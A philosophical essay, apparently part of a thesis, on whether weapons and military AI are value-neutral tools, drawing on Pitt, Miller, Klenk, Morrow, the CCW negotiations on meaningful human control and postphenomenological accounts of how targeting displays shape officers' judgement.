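The philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes, in another chapter of the volume that Kroes and Verbeek edited, look for a kind of value that an artefact could embody. They call a value final if people care about it for its own sake, and instrumental if people care about it only as a means to something else. A value is intrinsic if it depends on the object alone, and extrinsic if it depends on the object's relation to other things. Nobody disputes that tools are useful, so their instrumental value cannot settle whether they are morally neutral. Van de Poel and Kroes argue that artefacts can have extrinsic final value, which matters for its own sake but depends on the artefact's relation to people.

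Their example is a sea dike, whose function of keeping the sea out is hardly separable from the safety of the people behind it, whereas a knife's function is to cut, and whether the cutting does good is a separate matter. They also distinguish the value a designer intended, the value embodied in the design and the value realised in use. If an engineer wants to protect a village but builds a dike that the first storm will wash away, safety was intended but is not embodied in the design.

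Pitt can say that the engineer and the villagers value safety, and that the dike is a heap of clay that serves them. Van de Poel and Kroes agree that the dike has value only in relation to people, so it is not obvious what fact about the dike they and Pitt still dispute.

Miller thinks the dispute is about more than words, and he proposes a test. An artefact embodies a value if its function is value-laden, if certain physical features are necessary to perform it effectively, and if nothing else reasonably justifies those features. One of his examples is a city bench with high bars between the seats, which stop homeless people from lying down. Another, from the philosopher Eric Katz, is the furnaces of the Nazi death camps. They had extra chambers to burn bodies faster and did not keep different people's ashes apart, a combination that an ordinary crematorium would have had no reason to use.

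The test depends heavily on its last condition. A city official might say that the bars help old people stand up. And if Joerges is right that cost and the parkway rules explain the low bridges, the bridges fail Miller's test, although Miller, who accepts Winner's history for the sake of argument, uses them throughout his paper. The furnaces pass. Pitt's best reply is that their design is evidence of what the builders wanted, and that evidence of a value is not itself a value.

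Miller answers that neutrality would have bad practical consequences. If death camps were neutral, he argues, engineers asked to build one would have to weigh its possible good uses against its bad ones. This is not convincing, because Pitt's claim that artefacts contain no values does not commit him to thinking that their likely uses are evenly balanced. An engineer who knows what a furnace is for has a decisive reason to refuse to build it, whether or not the furnace itself contains values.

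### Affordances

Michael Klenk, also a philosopher, agrees that artefacts embody values but thinks the designer's intentions are the wrong basis for identifying them. Intentions are often impossible to discover, and an account that depends on them cannot explain how an object's values might change long after its design. Klenk bases his account on affordances, the actions that an object makes easier or more likely for certain people in certain circumstances. A low wall affords sitting to an adult and climbing to a child, whatever the builder intended. On Klenk's account, an object embodies values because people have reasons to welcome or regret what it affords. In *Artifacts and affordances*, Tollon (2021) also finds shortcomings in the account based on designed properties and sides with Klenk.

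This account explains how the harvester favoured large farms although nobody designed it to. It also makes the claim testable, because researchers can observe whether people with a device act differently from similar people with another. But Pitt can fairly ask which affordances count. A rifle can be used for hunting, murder, deterrence or propping open a door, and if it embodies a value for each use, his complaint about too many values applies again. Klenk can sensibly limit the list to actions that the rifle makes much likelier among its actual users, but then its value may differ between a farm and a front line. The two sides then agree about nearly everything except whether to call the result a property of the rifle.

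### Good people and bad incentives

David Morrow takes the neutrality thesis to say, roughly, that a new technology does net harm only if its users have bad preferences. He argues that this is false, without addressing whether objects themselves contain values. A technology can make it more rewarding to stop cooperating, so decent people end up with a result none of them wanted. It can also tempt people who discount the future too steeply into short-sighted choices.

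A hypothetical military case illustrates the first mechanism. Two armies are at war, and each can either check every target carefully or skip the checks. An army that skips them gains some military advantage, and the enemy loses the same amount. Both armies care about civilians, so each counts skipping the checks as a loss of 2. With the old equipment, the advantage is worth 1. New targeting software raises it to 3 because it lets an army that skips the checks attack many more targets.

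| What happens | One army's result, old equipment | The same army's result, new software |
|---|---|---|
| Both check | 0 | 0 |
| It skips, the enemy checks | 1 − 2 = −1 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| It checks, the enemy skips | −1 | −3 |
| Both skip | 1 − 1 − 2 = −2 | 3 − 3 − 2 = −2 |

With the old equipment, each army does better by checking, whatever the enemy does (0 beats −1, and −1 beats −2). With the new software, each does better by skipping the check (1 beats 0, and −2 beats −3). Both armies therefore skip and end up at −2, even though they care about civilians as much as before and would each get 0 if both checked.

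The numbers were chosen to produce this result, so they show only that it is possible. Pitt could reply that the commanders still choose, and that the enemy creates the pressure, not the software. The commanders do still choose, but the enemy was there before the software, and both sides checked then. This seems to me a successful argument against the strong claim, and it does not require anyone to find a value in a machine. It does not refute Pitt's own thesis, because he and Morrow mean different things by neutrality. Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi (2025), in *The Ethics of Technology*, compare the two positions and still describe the moral status of technology as contested.

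### A rifle, a laser and a jammer

Suppose a platoon has to stop an enemy observer on a hill from reporting its position by radio. The soldiers want only to get past him. If they use a rifle, they will probably kill or wound him. If they use a blinding laser, a type of weapon that states banned in 1995, they will blind him permanently. If they use a jammer, which transmits noise so that nearby receivers cannot pick out a signal, they will block his report and leave him unhurt. The aim is the same in all three cases but the outcomes are very different, so the strong claim fails for weapons.

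It is less clear whether each device embodies a value. The jammer is the most like a knife, because its design suits both protecting a convoy from a radio-detonated bomb and cutting off an ambulance crew from its hospital. A rifle has the narrower purpose of injuring people, which is always bad for whoever is hit, but the injury may serve defence or conquest.

The blinding laser comes closest to passing Miller's test. The eye's lens focuses some wavelengths of light on the retina, but the front of the eye absorbs light at around 1.5 micrometres, so many makers of laser rangefinders use that wavelength. A blinding weapon needs a wavelength that reaches the retina. Wavelength alone does not prove intent, since older rangefinders were dangerous to the retina too. But a laser with a wavelength and power suited to burning retinas, plus a sight for aiming at faces, has no reasonable purpose except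 blinding people. Most of the harm it does also comes after the battle, when the blinded person is no longer an enemy. Pitt would rightly say that all this tells us about the designers, but an inspector could learn it from the device alone.

### A value in a settings file

Software makes Pitt's challenge to point to the value easier to meet. Imagine that the program in the white van case shows the officer only vehicles that score above a cut-off. Let p be the probability that a vehicle really carries a rocket crew, b the harm of letting a real crew go, and c the harm of attacking a vehicle that turns out to be something else. If these were the only considerations, a strike would be the better bet when p × b is greater than (1 − p) × c, which is the same as saying that p is greater than c / (b + c). A cut-off of 0.8 is then correct only if c is four times b. With 0.5, the two mistakes count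 equally. (The law does not let a commander decide by this sum alone, and a program's score may not be a true probability.)

A person who opens the settings file can work out how the program trades one mistake against the other. Pitt cites a similar argument by the philosopher Richard Rudner, who pointed out in 1953 that scientists cannot decide how much evidence is enough without weighing the two ways of being wrong. Pitt accepts the point but says it shows only that human decisions are value-laden, which he considers trivial, and adds nothing about artefacts.

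But perhaps a programmer typed 0.8 because it was a round number, and nobody thought about what it implied. The program still treats a wrongly attacked van as four times as bad as an escaped crew. Because no person has endorsed that ratio, it is not a value by Pitt's definition. He can keep the definition, but the neutrality thesis then offers little reassurance, since a neutral program could determine which families an officer is asked to consider killing.

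### Making a difference without being an agent

An essay from IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, argues against the neutrality thesis on the grounds that autonomous weapons "can kill people by themselves". This is true in one sense, as it is of landmines, but it does not show that either weapon acts for reasons or deserves blame.

Kroes and Verbeek keep these questions apart in their introduction. One can hold that artefacts embody values without holding that they are moral agents. A flight of steps at the entrance to a courthouse keeps out people in wheelchairs. The steps make a moral difference and the city ought to add a ramp, but steps can't make decisions and it makes no sense to blame them. The same goes for the cut-off in the settings file. Some philosophers hold that a gunman and his gun act together as a single agent, but that further claim needs its own argument.

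The weak claim therefore survives all of these objections. Pitt worries that people who deny neutrality will blame their tools for what they do. Miller replies that people who affirm neutrality can use it as an excuse too, and cites Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who presented himself as an architect concerned only with technical matters. Neither excuse works. If every value we find in a weapon belongs to the people who made it or use it, as Pitt says, then its makers bear some responsibility too, including whoever picked the laser's wavelength or typed 0.8.

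## How policy on autonomous weapons treats machines as tools

In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Schwarz writes that much of the public debate "knowingly or unknowingly embraces an instrumentalist position". Schwarz suspects that policy on autonomous weapons usually covers only the officer who presses "approve". Under such rules, the person who typed 0.8 into a settings file would not be accountable.

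She does not find this surprising. It is reasonable to think that a soldier controls his rifle and answers for misusing it, and officials apply the same reasoning to software. She finds the same habit in some just war theorists, who imagine a person with a flame-thrower or a ray gun and ask what he is morally permitted to do with it. She objects that this ignores how having the weapon might change what he thinks he ought to do.

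The words "knowingly or unknowingly" make the claim hard to test, because a critic can find an unstated assumption in almost any document. Making people responsible for weapons does not show that a text is instrumentalist, since most critics of instrumentalism want that too. What governments write about design and the conditions for control is more revealing. Someone who thinks of weapons as neutral tools will say little about design beyond whether the weapon works, and will assume that a person who can stop a weapon controls it.

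### Two American texts

In August 2018 the US delegation in Geneva argued in a working paper on human-machine interaction that the key issue was ensuring that machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. This is the means claim in almost pure form. The delegation therefore advised testing weapons, training operators and writing clear procedures to prevent attacks on unintended targets. On this reasoning, automation can serve human judgement, because a bomb that steers itself onto the chosen building carries out the commander's intention better than one guided by hand.

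The same paper contains an example that Schwarz might have used. An operator could control every aspect of a weapon and still approve each recommended strike by reflex, exercising little or no judgement. He would be much like the officer who has a minute for each of sixty vans. The US delegation used the example to argue that rules should refer to judgement over the use of force instead of control over the weapon. The Americans opposed binding rules and may have preferred the vaguer word for that reason, but they clearly recognised that an operator can control a weapon without thinking about how it is used.

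The Pentagon's rules are in Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. According to the 2018 paper, "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because the right amount of judgement varies with the weapon, the kind of fighting and even the particular function.

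The directive goes well beyond telling users to behave responsibly, and much of it is about design. Engineers must build an interface that trained operators can readily understand, with clear procedures for switching functions on and off and a display of the system's state. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before units receive them. But the directive covers weapon systems, so software that only ranks vans on a screen in a headquarters may fall outside it.

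American officials do not always describe AI as a tool. Schwarz quotes a research programme that promised infantry squads AI "as a true partner". She also describes ATLAS, an army project to help ground vehicles find and engage targets three times faster than crews can by hand. When the press took it for a killer robot, the army stressed that the software only lists objects for the operator to choose from, and one of its engineers compared it to "an extra soldier in the tank". The phrase may be salesmanship, but an instrumentalist would not call software a soldier, so it is some evidence against the claim that policy simply treats machines as tools. Schwarz could answer that the army would still hold only the human crew responsible.

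### "Accountability cannot be transferred to machines"

In 2019 the CCW states adopted eleven guiding principles. One is that humans must retain responsibility for decisions about using weapons, because accountability cannot be transferred to machines. Few in the debate dispute this principle. The United States and Russia accepted it, and Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition that campaigns for a treaty, welcomed its inclusion in the draft that the Geneva group discussed in March 2026.

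The principle can mean that a weapon cannot be tried in court, which is true, or that some person is always answerable for what the weapon does. Instrumentalists need the second meaning, but it does not follow from the first. A storm cannot be held to account either, and we do not conclude that somebody must be to blame for it. The principle does not settle whether autonomous weapons leave harms for which nobody is responsible. It makes most sense as an instruction to governments to organise their forces so that somebody will be answerable, which a government might need because this does not happen by itself.

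Another principle in the 2019 text is that states should not anthropomorphise these technologies when they make policy. This rules out treating a weapon as a person, but a state can accept it and still think that the weapon's design makes a moral difference. Schwarz herself insists that moral agency must rest entirely with human beings, because only they can show mercy or pity. Under a third principle, states should assess and reduce risks during design and testing. The text therefore clearly holds people responsible, without implying that design is neutral.

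### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a small British organisation, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Its argument started from two premises. The first was that almost everyone finds it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second was that a person who presses "fire" when a computer prompts them, without clearly understanding the situation, does not have control in any substantive sense. The organisation asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks and invited governments to work out what would count as meaningful.

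Governments quickly took up the phrase "meaningful human control". According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Majority call for a new ban treaty* (2018), Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a treaty to secure such control over the critical functions of weapons, meaning selecting and attacking targets. Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States opposed negotiating a treaty. France and Germany suggested a non-binding declaration, but this also failed because the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decides by consensus.

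Schwarz lists the usual requirements for meaningful human control. The operator must make a conscious decision, with enough information about the target, the system and the setting, and must have training and enough time to intervene. The system must be predictable, transparent, reliable and properly tested. About half of these requirements apply to the machine, which an instrumentalist might not expect, since instrumentalists start by assuming that the user has control. Article 36 started from the worry that the way a weapon works can deprive its user of control.

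Campaigners do not take human control for granted. Stop Killer Robots told delegates that meaningful responsibility is possible only if there is meaningful human control. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that the coalition also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that people cannot meaningfully control. That prohibition would be pointless if people could always control autonomous weapons.

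Campaigners assume that people can control some autonomous weapons and that experts can tell which ones. Schwarz doubts that people can control weapons that rely on AI, because of limits on what operators can notice, know and do in time. If she is right, a test for human control, applied honestly, would move AI weapons from the regulated category to the prohibited one, and many campaigners would be content with that. But governments might apply the test dishonestly or carelessly. A ministry could train its operators, add a stop button and certify the weapon as under meaningful human control without changing how people use it. Philosophers have tried to make the standard more exact by asking whether a system responds to human reasons and whether someone understands it well enough to answer for it, but a ministry would still have to apply these criteria to its own weapons.

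### How the Geneva wording changed

The main phrases for the human role can be set side by side.

| Source | Wording |
|---|---|
| Article 36, 2013 | "meaningful human control" |
| US directive, 2012 and 2023 | "appropriate levels of human judgment" |
| Geneva draft, December 2025 | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" |
| Geneva report, September 2026 | "control and human judgment" |

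The December 2025 draft's wording was a compromise between the American term, "judgement", and the campaigners' term, "control". In that draft, the GGE on LAWS treated human judgement and control as a condition for using these weapons lawfully. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* explains that the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had earlier asked whether people could exercise them indirectly, before the system selects a target. If so, the air-defence officer who set a sector and a minimum speed two hours before the launch would have exercised judgement and control. Italy later said of the adopted report that people exercise both "directly or indirectly", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-generated transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026.

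The December draft listed practical measures for states. They should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. They should prevent a system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, and make sure that people can deactivate it in time. They should also provide understandable interfaces and reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for contrary information. The call to reduce automation bias implies that machines can affect their users' judgement. It is the best evidence in the Geneva texts against Schwarz's diagnosis, though the draft gives it only one line.

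Much changed in the final week of talks. On 1 September, in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Bonnie Docherty urged delegates to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". The phrase they agreed on attaches it only to "judgment". Human Rights Watch still takes the report to affirm human control, and most readers probably will too. But a lawyer could argue from the word order that one piece of software may control another.

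Two days later the chair presented a revised draft. According to the United Nations transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the text now required only that systems *can be* understood. This is a large concession, because software that an officer could understand given an afternoon would meet the requirement even if he had only a minute. The chair also removed a paragraph on weapons manufacture. Some delegations thought "shall" sounded too much like a treaty, while the chair feared that "should" would weaken duties that states already have.

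Human Rights Watch reports that the group made further cuts before adopting the text, removing the references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The group also narrowed the legal scope from international law in general to international humanitarian law. Human Rights Watch blames certain states, "including Russia and the United States". Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, and Panama regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply human judgement in practice.

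The ICRC had warned in August that the requirements for testing, predictability and reliability were essential to meaningful human control. Dropping design was also a retreat from the group's earlier position. In 2023 the group had concluded that states must ensure compliance with the law throughout a weapon's life cycle, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023). The 2026 report still includes measures for different stages of the life cycle, so the group did not abandon the idea completely.

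### An outlook, or a wish for flexibility?

At first sight, the cuts support Schwarz. By omitting design and development, the text concentrates on use, which is where an instrumentalist thinks right and wrong begin. It also drops predictability and explainability, two properties of the machine that might help a person judge well.

But instrumentalism cannot explain the other cuts. An instrumentalist has no objection to asking commanders to consider ethics, because on that view commanders are the people who should. Instrumentalism also gives no reason to mention humanitarian law but leave out human rights law. A government that wants as few commitments as possible has a reason to make all of these cuts.

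Domestic American policy supports the same conclusion. In 2020 the Defense Department adopted principles stating that its AI should be traceable and reliable, and Directive 3000.09 covers design at length. Earlier administrations wrote both documents, so they may not reflect what the negotiators of 2026 believed. Still, it is hard to argue that the department as an institution considers design morally irrelevant. It seems to accept design standards when it sets and interprets them itself.

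Other evidence also suggests that governments want flexibility, to protect their freedom of action and their arms industries. *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes Washington as seeking flexibility, including on the exercise of human judgement. The chair said that some delegations objected to the terms in the paragraph on predictability because they have no agreed meaning in humanitarian law. In a statement recorded in a United Nations transcript, Türkiye insisted that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard, does not require constant direct control, and obliges nobody to share source code or training data.

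Flexibility is therefore the better explanation for the cuts, but Schwarz can still point to their effect. Whatever the negotiators believed, an official who consults the adopted report in a few years will find less about the makers of weapons than the drafts contained. This matters because makers decide a great deal early on. At a briefing listed by UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, the research institute SIPRI described procurement, which happens long before an officer uses the system, as the stage at which armed forces specify how people and machines will interact.

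### The November conference

By September, 76 states supported negotiating binding rules. According to Human Rights Watch, 70 of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128 members. Before the Review Conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed starting negotiations (Jamaica Gleaner, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). The proposal failed. The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, and that several formal meetings had to be cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure.

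According to Anews, the conference settled for the two-year extension after a night of bargaining, and the expert group is to use that time to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and pointed to a resolution that 163 states had supported in a UN General Assembly committee in October. However, a General Assembly resolution cannot override the consensus rule in Geneva.

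At the preparatory meeting in September, governments had explained their positions in more detail. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It called human control important and wanted each state to decide its form. The United States asked for several more years of work on how existing law applies. Austria said that humans must always remain in control and called for a protocol. Switzerland and South Africa also wanted negotiations, and France was willing to accept them if others agreed. China asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone, while India wanted more time and warned against stigmatising new technology. Britain, Japan and South Korea mainly stressed that the work should stay within the CCW.

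Russia and Austria both say that people must control weapons and accept that the law applies to the people who use them. They disagree about whether this calls for a treaty. A Reuters report in ThePrint shows how the same premise can support either conclusion. Opponents of a treaty say that existing law is sufficient. Some supporters reply that new rules must close possible gaps in accountability because the law places obligations on states and individuals, not machines.

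Even if Schwarz is right that most governments share instrumentalist assumptions, those assumptions do not explain which governments want a treaty. Military interest explains it better. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots observed in 2018 that the states opposing a treaty, apart from Australia, were those most involved in developing autonomous weapons.

### Why the law speaks of persons

Lawyers have a practical reason to write as instrumentalists do, because law depends on someone who can understand and obey its rules and suffer its punishments. In 1946 the Nuremberg tribunal said that crimes against international law "are committed by men, not by abstract entities". The judges were thinking of defendants who blamed the state, but the reasoning applies equally well to an officer who blames a computer. Schwarz recognises the appeal of the instrumental view and cites Gunkel's remark that it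 locates accountability in a "widely accepted and seemingly intuitive" place.

Legal texts offer only limited evidence that states hold an instrumentalist view of technology. When states write that obligations fall on people and not on machines, they may be expressing that view, or they may just be identifying who has to obey. A drafter who believed that software shapes its users' decisions would have to write the same sentence.

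Weapons law also requires close attention to objects. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, after which the organisation Article 36 is named, requires a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether using it would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own rules. Government lawyers therefore examine a weapon, and can reject it, before it is used in combat.

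An instrumentalist can reply, largely correctly, that the lawyers are examining expected use. A weapon usually passes if it has some lawful use, and the lawyer then attaches conditions. But the use of software that learns is difficult to predict without examining how engineers built and trained it. An update can also turn it into something the lawyers never reviewed. The December draft called for new reviews after modifications that significantly affect how a system finds and attacks targets. France and the United States both listed the review of modified systems among the issues the group had left unfinished.

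Bans on whole types of weapon are stronger counter-evidence. The 1995 protocol to the CCW prohibits laser weapons "specifically designed, as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions", to blind people permanently. It does not cover blindness that a soldier causes incidentally with a rangefinder or another legitimate laser. The law thus treats two devices that can cause the same injury differently because of what their designers built them to do. An army also cannot keep a blinding weapon by promising to aim it only at people it could lawfully shoot.

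The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter many small bombs, but exempts a munition if it contains fewer than ten bomblets and each one weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and attack a single target, and has electronic mechanisms to destroy and deactivate itself. The negotiators evidently thought these details would affect how many civilians died after a war. They also made a limited form of autonomy, the ability to find one target, a condition of the exemption.

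Pitt could accept all this. He would say that states ban a weapon because they expect people to do harm with it, without supposing that the weapon contains a value. This preserves the value-neutrality thesis but does not support Schwarz's diagnosis, because Pitt would be conceding that governments regulate design for moral reasons. Where governments have agreed on bans, they have long treated weapons as more than neutral tools. They began to do so with autonomous weapons but partly drew back in September 2026.

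### The Pentagon and its supplier

Early in 2026 the US defence department fell out with Anthropic, whose AI model Claude it was already using on classified networks. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts should permit any lawful use. Anthropic insisted on keeping two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The department replied that it had no intention of using the model for either, but that a supplier could not dictate terms to the armed forces. In late February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. In March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued.

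The department takes a familiar instrumentalist position. An aircraft manufacturer does not choose the air force's targets, and on this view a software company has no better claim to do so. The user decides how to use the technology within the law, and the supplier's role ends once it has delivered a working product. There is also a democratic argument for this position, since voters can remove a president but not a company's board.

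An instrumentalist can easily accept Anthropic's position on fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough for them and that the company had offered to help improve reliability. He did not say that the weapons were wrong in themselves. His objection resembles a hammer maker's warning that the head may fly off, a case in which an instrumentalist already excuses the carpenter. In its exception for surveillance, however, the company objected to a purpose and claimed that a maker shares responsibility for what its customers foreseeably do.

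The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about who may set limits on a tool's use. Neither based its case on the possibility that the model would change how an officer judges a target, which is Schwarz's main concern. To that extent, the dispute supports her description of the debate.

But one of the government's arguments fits badly with the idea of a tool under its user's control. Its lawyers told the court that Anthropic might disable the model or alter its behaviour during a military operation, which the company denied it could do. Nobody would have this worry about a hammer, but it is at least intelligible for a model that its maker trains and updates. So is the less dramatic worry that an officer may be relying on the maker's training choices without knowing that anyone made them. Those choices affect what the model will refuse, what it will recommend and how confident it will sound.

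## Technological mediation: how devices shape what users see and do

An officer can depend on a software company's training choices without noticing them, much as a driver who wears glasses notices the road and not the lenses. Postphenomenology studies how particular devices come between people and the world in this way. It grew out of phenomenology, the school of philosophy to which Heidegger belonged, which describes experience as people live through it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* treats the American philosopher Don Ihde as postphenomenology's main representative. Ihde dropped Heidegger's general claims about the essence of technology and studied individual devices, such as telescopes and sound recorders.

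In his early work, Heidegger observed that a carpenter driving in a nail attends to the nail and notices the hammer only when it breaks. The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek builds on this observation in *Materializing Morality* (2006), arguing that a tool can escape its user's notice and still affect what he perceives and does. Verbeek calls this influence technological mediation. An instrumentalist might instead take the carpenter's inattention to the hammer as a sign of how completely it serves him.

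### Ihde's four relations

Phenomenologists say that experience has "intentionality", which means that it is always directed at something, as when a person sees a tree or fears a dog. The word does not refer here to plans or purposes. In the diagrams that Ihde and his followers use, an arrow stands for this directedness, a dash joins two things without specifying how they are connected, and brackets group things.

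| Relation | Notation | Military example |
|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | (human – technology) → world | A soldier looks through a night sight |
| Hermeneutic | human → (technology – world) | An operator reads a radar display |
| Alterity | human → technology (– world) | A tank crew talks to a targeting assistant |
| Background | human (– technology – world) | A data network runs unnoticed |

In an embodiment relation, the device becomes part of how a person perceives the world. With practice, a soldier wearing night-vision goggles stops noticing them and just sees the figure by the wall. But many of these goggles don't show natural colours and have a field of view of only about 40 degrees. A soldier who feels that he can see in the dark may miss a second figure a few steps to the left.

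"Hermeneutic" means concerned with interpretation. The radar operator looks at the display, not through it, and has to interpret a symbol and two numbers. Ihde's example is a thermometer, which shows the temperature without making the reader feel cold, and an online course on FutureLearn adds the beeping of a metal detector. The brackets now group the device with the world, because the operator often has no other access to the aircraft. She can be wrong about the aircraft because she misreads the display or because the display is wrong.

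In an alterity relation ("alterity" means otherness), a person interacts with the device itself, as people do with a cash machine, and pays less attention to the rest of the world. Ihde calls the device a "quasi-other", something people treat a little like another person without mistaking it for one. A tank crew is in this relation when it asks a voice assistant what is behind the ridge and then argues with the answer. Describing AI as a soldier's partner encourages soldiers to relate to it this way.

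Users do not notice background devices while the devices are working. If a headquarters network delivers drone video four seconds late, the officer is judging what has already happened, and the screen may not show the delay.

### Amplify, reduce, invite, inhibit

Ihde noticed that a device which amplifies some aspects of a scene usually reduces others. An infrared camera pointed at a tree loses most of what the naked eye would see, but it reveals whether the tree is healthy. Verbeek adds a parallel account of action, adapted from the French sociologist Bruno Latour, in which devices invite some actions and inhibit others. "Invite" and "inhibit" are metaphors, and the idea is close to that of affordances. A speed bump "invites" drivers to slow down because driving over it fast would damage their shock absorbers. A road sign also slows drivers, but only if they read it and care what it says.

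Ultrasound scanning is Verbeek's best example because it changes both perception and action. A scan makes it easy to measure the thickness of a fetus's neck, which indicates the risk of Down's syndrome. Parents who only wanted to see their child now have a risk figure and must decide what to do about it. Davis (2016) explains in *Philosophy of Technology ‘Un-Disciplined’* that, on Verbeek's argument, even refusing the scan may come to look irresponsible. The machine helps determine the options parents must choose between, without forcing them to take any particular one.

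Verbeek, in *Cyborg intentionality*, adds that devices can be directed at the world in their own way. A sound recorder on a café table picks up the coffee machine as loudly as the conversation, whereas the people at the table hardly hear it. Someone who plays the recording back is directed at the result of the recorder's own selection. Verbeek calls this composite intentionality and replaces the dash in Ihde's hermeneutic diagram with a second arrow:

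human → (technology → world)

The second arrow, from the device to the world, is useful for describing software that learns. A radar responds to reflected radio waves, and its operator is trained in what they can and cannot show. A target-recognition system responds to whatever features separated the labelled vehicles in its training pictures, perhaps the shape of a roof rack or the time of day, and the officer using it may not know which. Verbeek's argument requires only that a device respond selectively, and "intentionality" is a misleadingly grand word for that. A thermometer responds selectively to temperature, but it isn't about anything in the way a thought is.

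### One screen, two designs

Suppose the officer who must decide about the white van has a map on his screen. Red boxes mark probable military vehicles and green boxes mark civilian ones. When he clicks on the van's red box, a panel opens with the label, the score of 87 per cent and a large "approve" button. To reject the recommendation, he has to open a menu and choose a reason.

| Effect | On this screen |
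|---|---|
| Amplifies | Vehicles that resemble labelled military ones; the contrast between red and green; one number |
| Reduces | People on foot; vehicles that scored below the cut-off; the age of the video; where the number came from |
| Invites | Working through the red boxes in turn; asking whether 87 is high enough; approving |
| Inhibits | Watching the van for ten minutes; questioning the label; rejecting, which takes more clicks |

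Anyone could draw up this list without doing empirical research, and it does not measure how strong any of the effects are, but it does suggest what to change. For example, the engineers could show what each source contributed to the score and leave everything else the same.

Say that one van in ten in the district belongs to a rocket crew, so that the odds before any evidence are 1 to 9. The drone video shows a long object under a tarpaulin, which is twice as common among the crews' vans as among others, and the odds rise to 2 to 9. Intercepted signals place a certain phone in the van, one that has called an enemy commander. Such a phone is thirty times as common among the crews' vans. If the two clues are independent, the odds become 60 to 9, and the probability is 60/69, or 87 per cent. Without the phone it would be 2/11, or 18 per cent. (Real software may not combine its evidence so neatly.)

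The new panel therefore reads "video: weak; phone: strong; without phone: 18 per cent". The van, the evidence and the arithmetic are the same in both designs, but the officer, who asked himself whether 87 was enough when he used the old panel, is now likely to ask who has the phone. If an intelligence analyst tells him that the crew sold it at a market last week, little evidence for the strike remains, and the van should never have passed a cut-off of 0.8.

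Engineers can choose what a display leaves out, but every display leaves something out. The new panel doesn't show who else is on the farm track. It also takes longer to read, so an officer with a minute for each van may see the word "strong" and approve.

### Drones and swarms

The philosopher Oliver Müller applied Ihde's four relations to drone warfare. He thinks the debate about autonomous weapons focuses too much on whether machines could behave ethically and too little on how people change when they act with machines.

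Under embodiment, Müller describes a new mixture of distance and closeness. A drone operator may be thousands of miles from a man and still watch him for weeks, closely enough to learn his habits. Some scholars think this close view leads the operator to see the man as a person again, while others think it gives the operator a hunter's intimacy with his prey. Müller does not settle this, and he notes that he knows of no interviews asking operators whether they experience the drone as an extension of themselves. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) cites research on drone operators in which physical distance did not reliably bring psychological distance.

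Müller also considers people living under drones. Residents of some areas of Pakistan and Yemen have reported living with the knowledge that a drone they cannot see may be watching them and could strike at any time. He argues that they absorb the drone's view of them and change how they behave in public. This usefully extends Ihde's scheme to people who do not use the drone at all.

Müller's account of the hermeneutic relation bears most directly on decision support. The operator always sees a figure *as* something, such as a farmer or a suspect, and the system's purpose leads the operator to ask whether the figure is a suspect. When software marks the figure first, the operator has to interpret the software's interpretation. The operator then has two alterity relations, one with the human being on the screen and one with a machine that behaves like a colleague. On background relations, Müller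 suggests that war by remote control could become so ordinary in a peaceful society that its government starts wars more readily. That may be true, but it is a claim about politics that a description of the operator's experience cannot establish.

Writing around 2020, Müller considered fully autonomous combat drones a distant prospect, if they were possible at all. The loitering munitions reported from Ukraine have made that judgement outdated. His interest in shared decisions remains more relevant, because most of the AI that armed forces use for targeting is still decision support.

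A single operator can't watch forty video feeds, so a swarm's display has to summarise more. Longo's report, which deals mainly with rescue, comes from a Dutch project developing swarms for both soldiers and rescue workers. A swarm display may highlight survivors' body heat and obscure areas where the sensor readings are uncertain. In one experiment that Longo cites, a drone's heart rate estimates were off by 14.3 beats per minute overall, and the method failed in a third of the recordings. Movement, blood, dirt and skin tone all affected the results. If the screen reduces such estimates to a category and a score, the rescuer approves the category without seeing how uncertain it is.

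Longo recommends displays that mark conflicts between sensors and distinguish a measured position from a predicted one. One existing system for sorting casualties from the air has a separate violet category for people whom nobody could ethically declare dead from a distance. A targeting screen with only red and green boxes has no equivalent, although "cannot tell from here" may be the most accurate description of the van. Longo offers these recommendations as working hypotheses and leaves open how best to present confidence scores.

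### Are these just good and bad tools?

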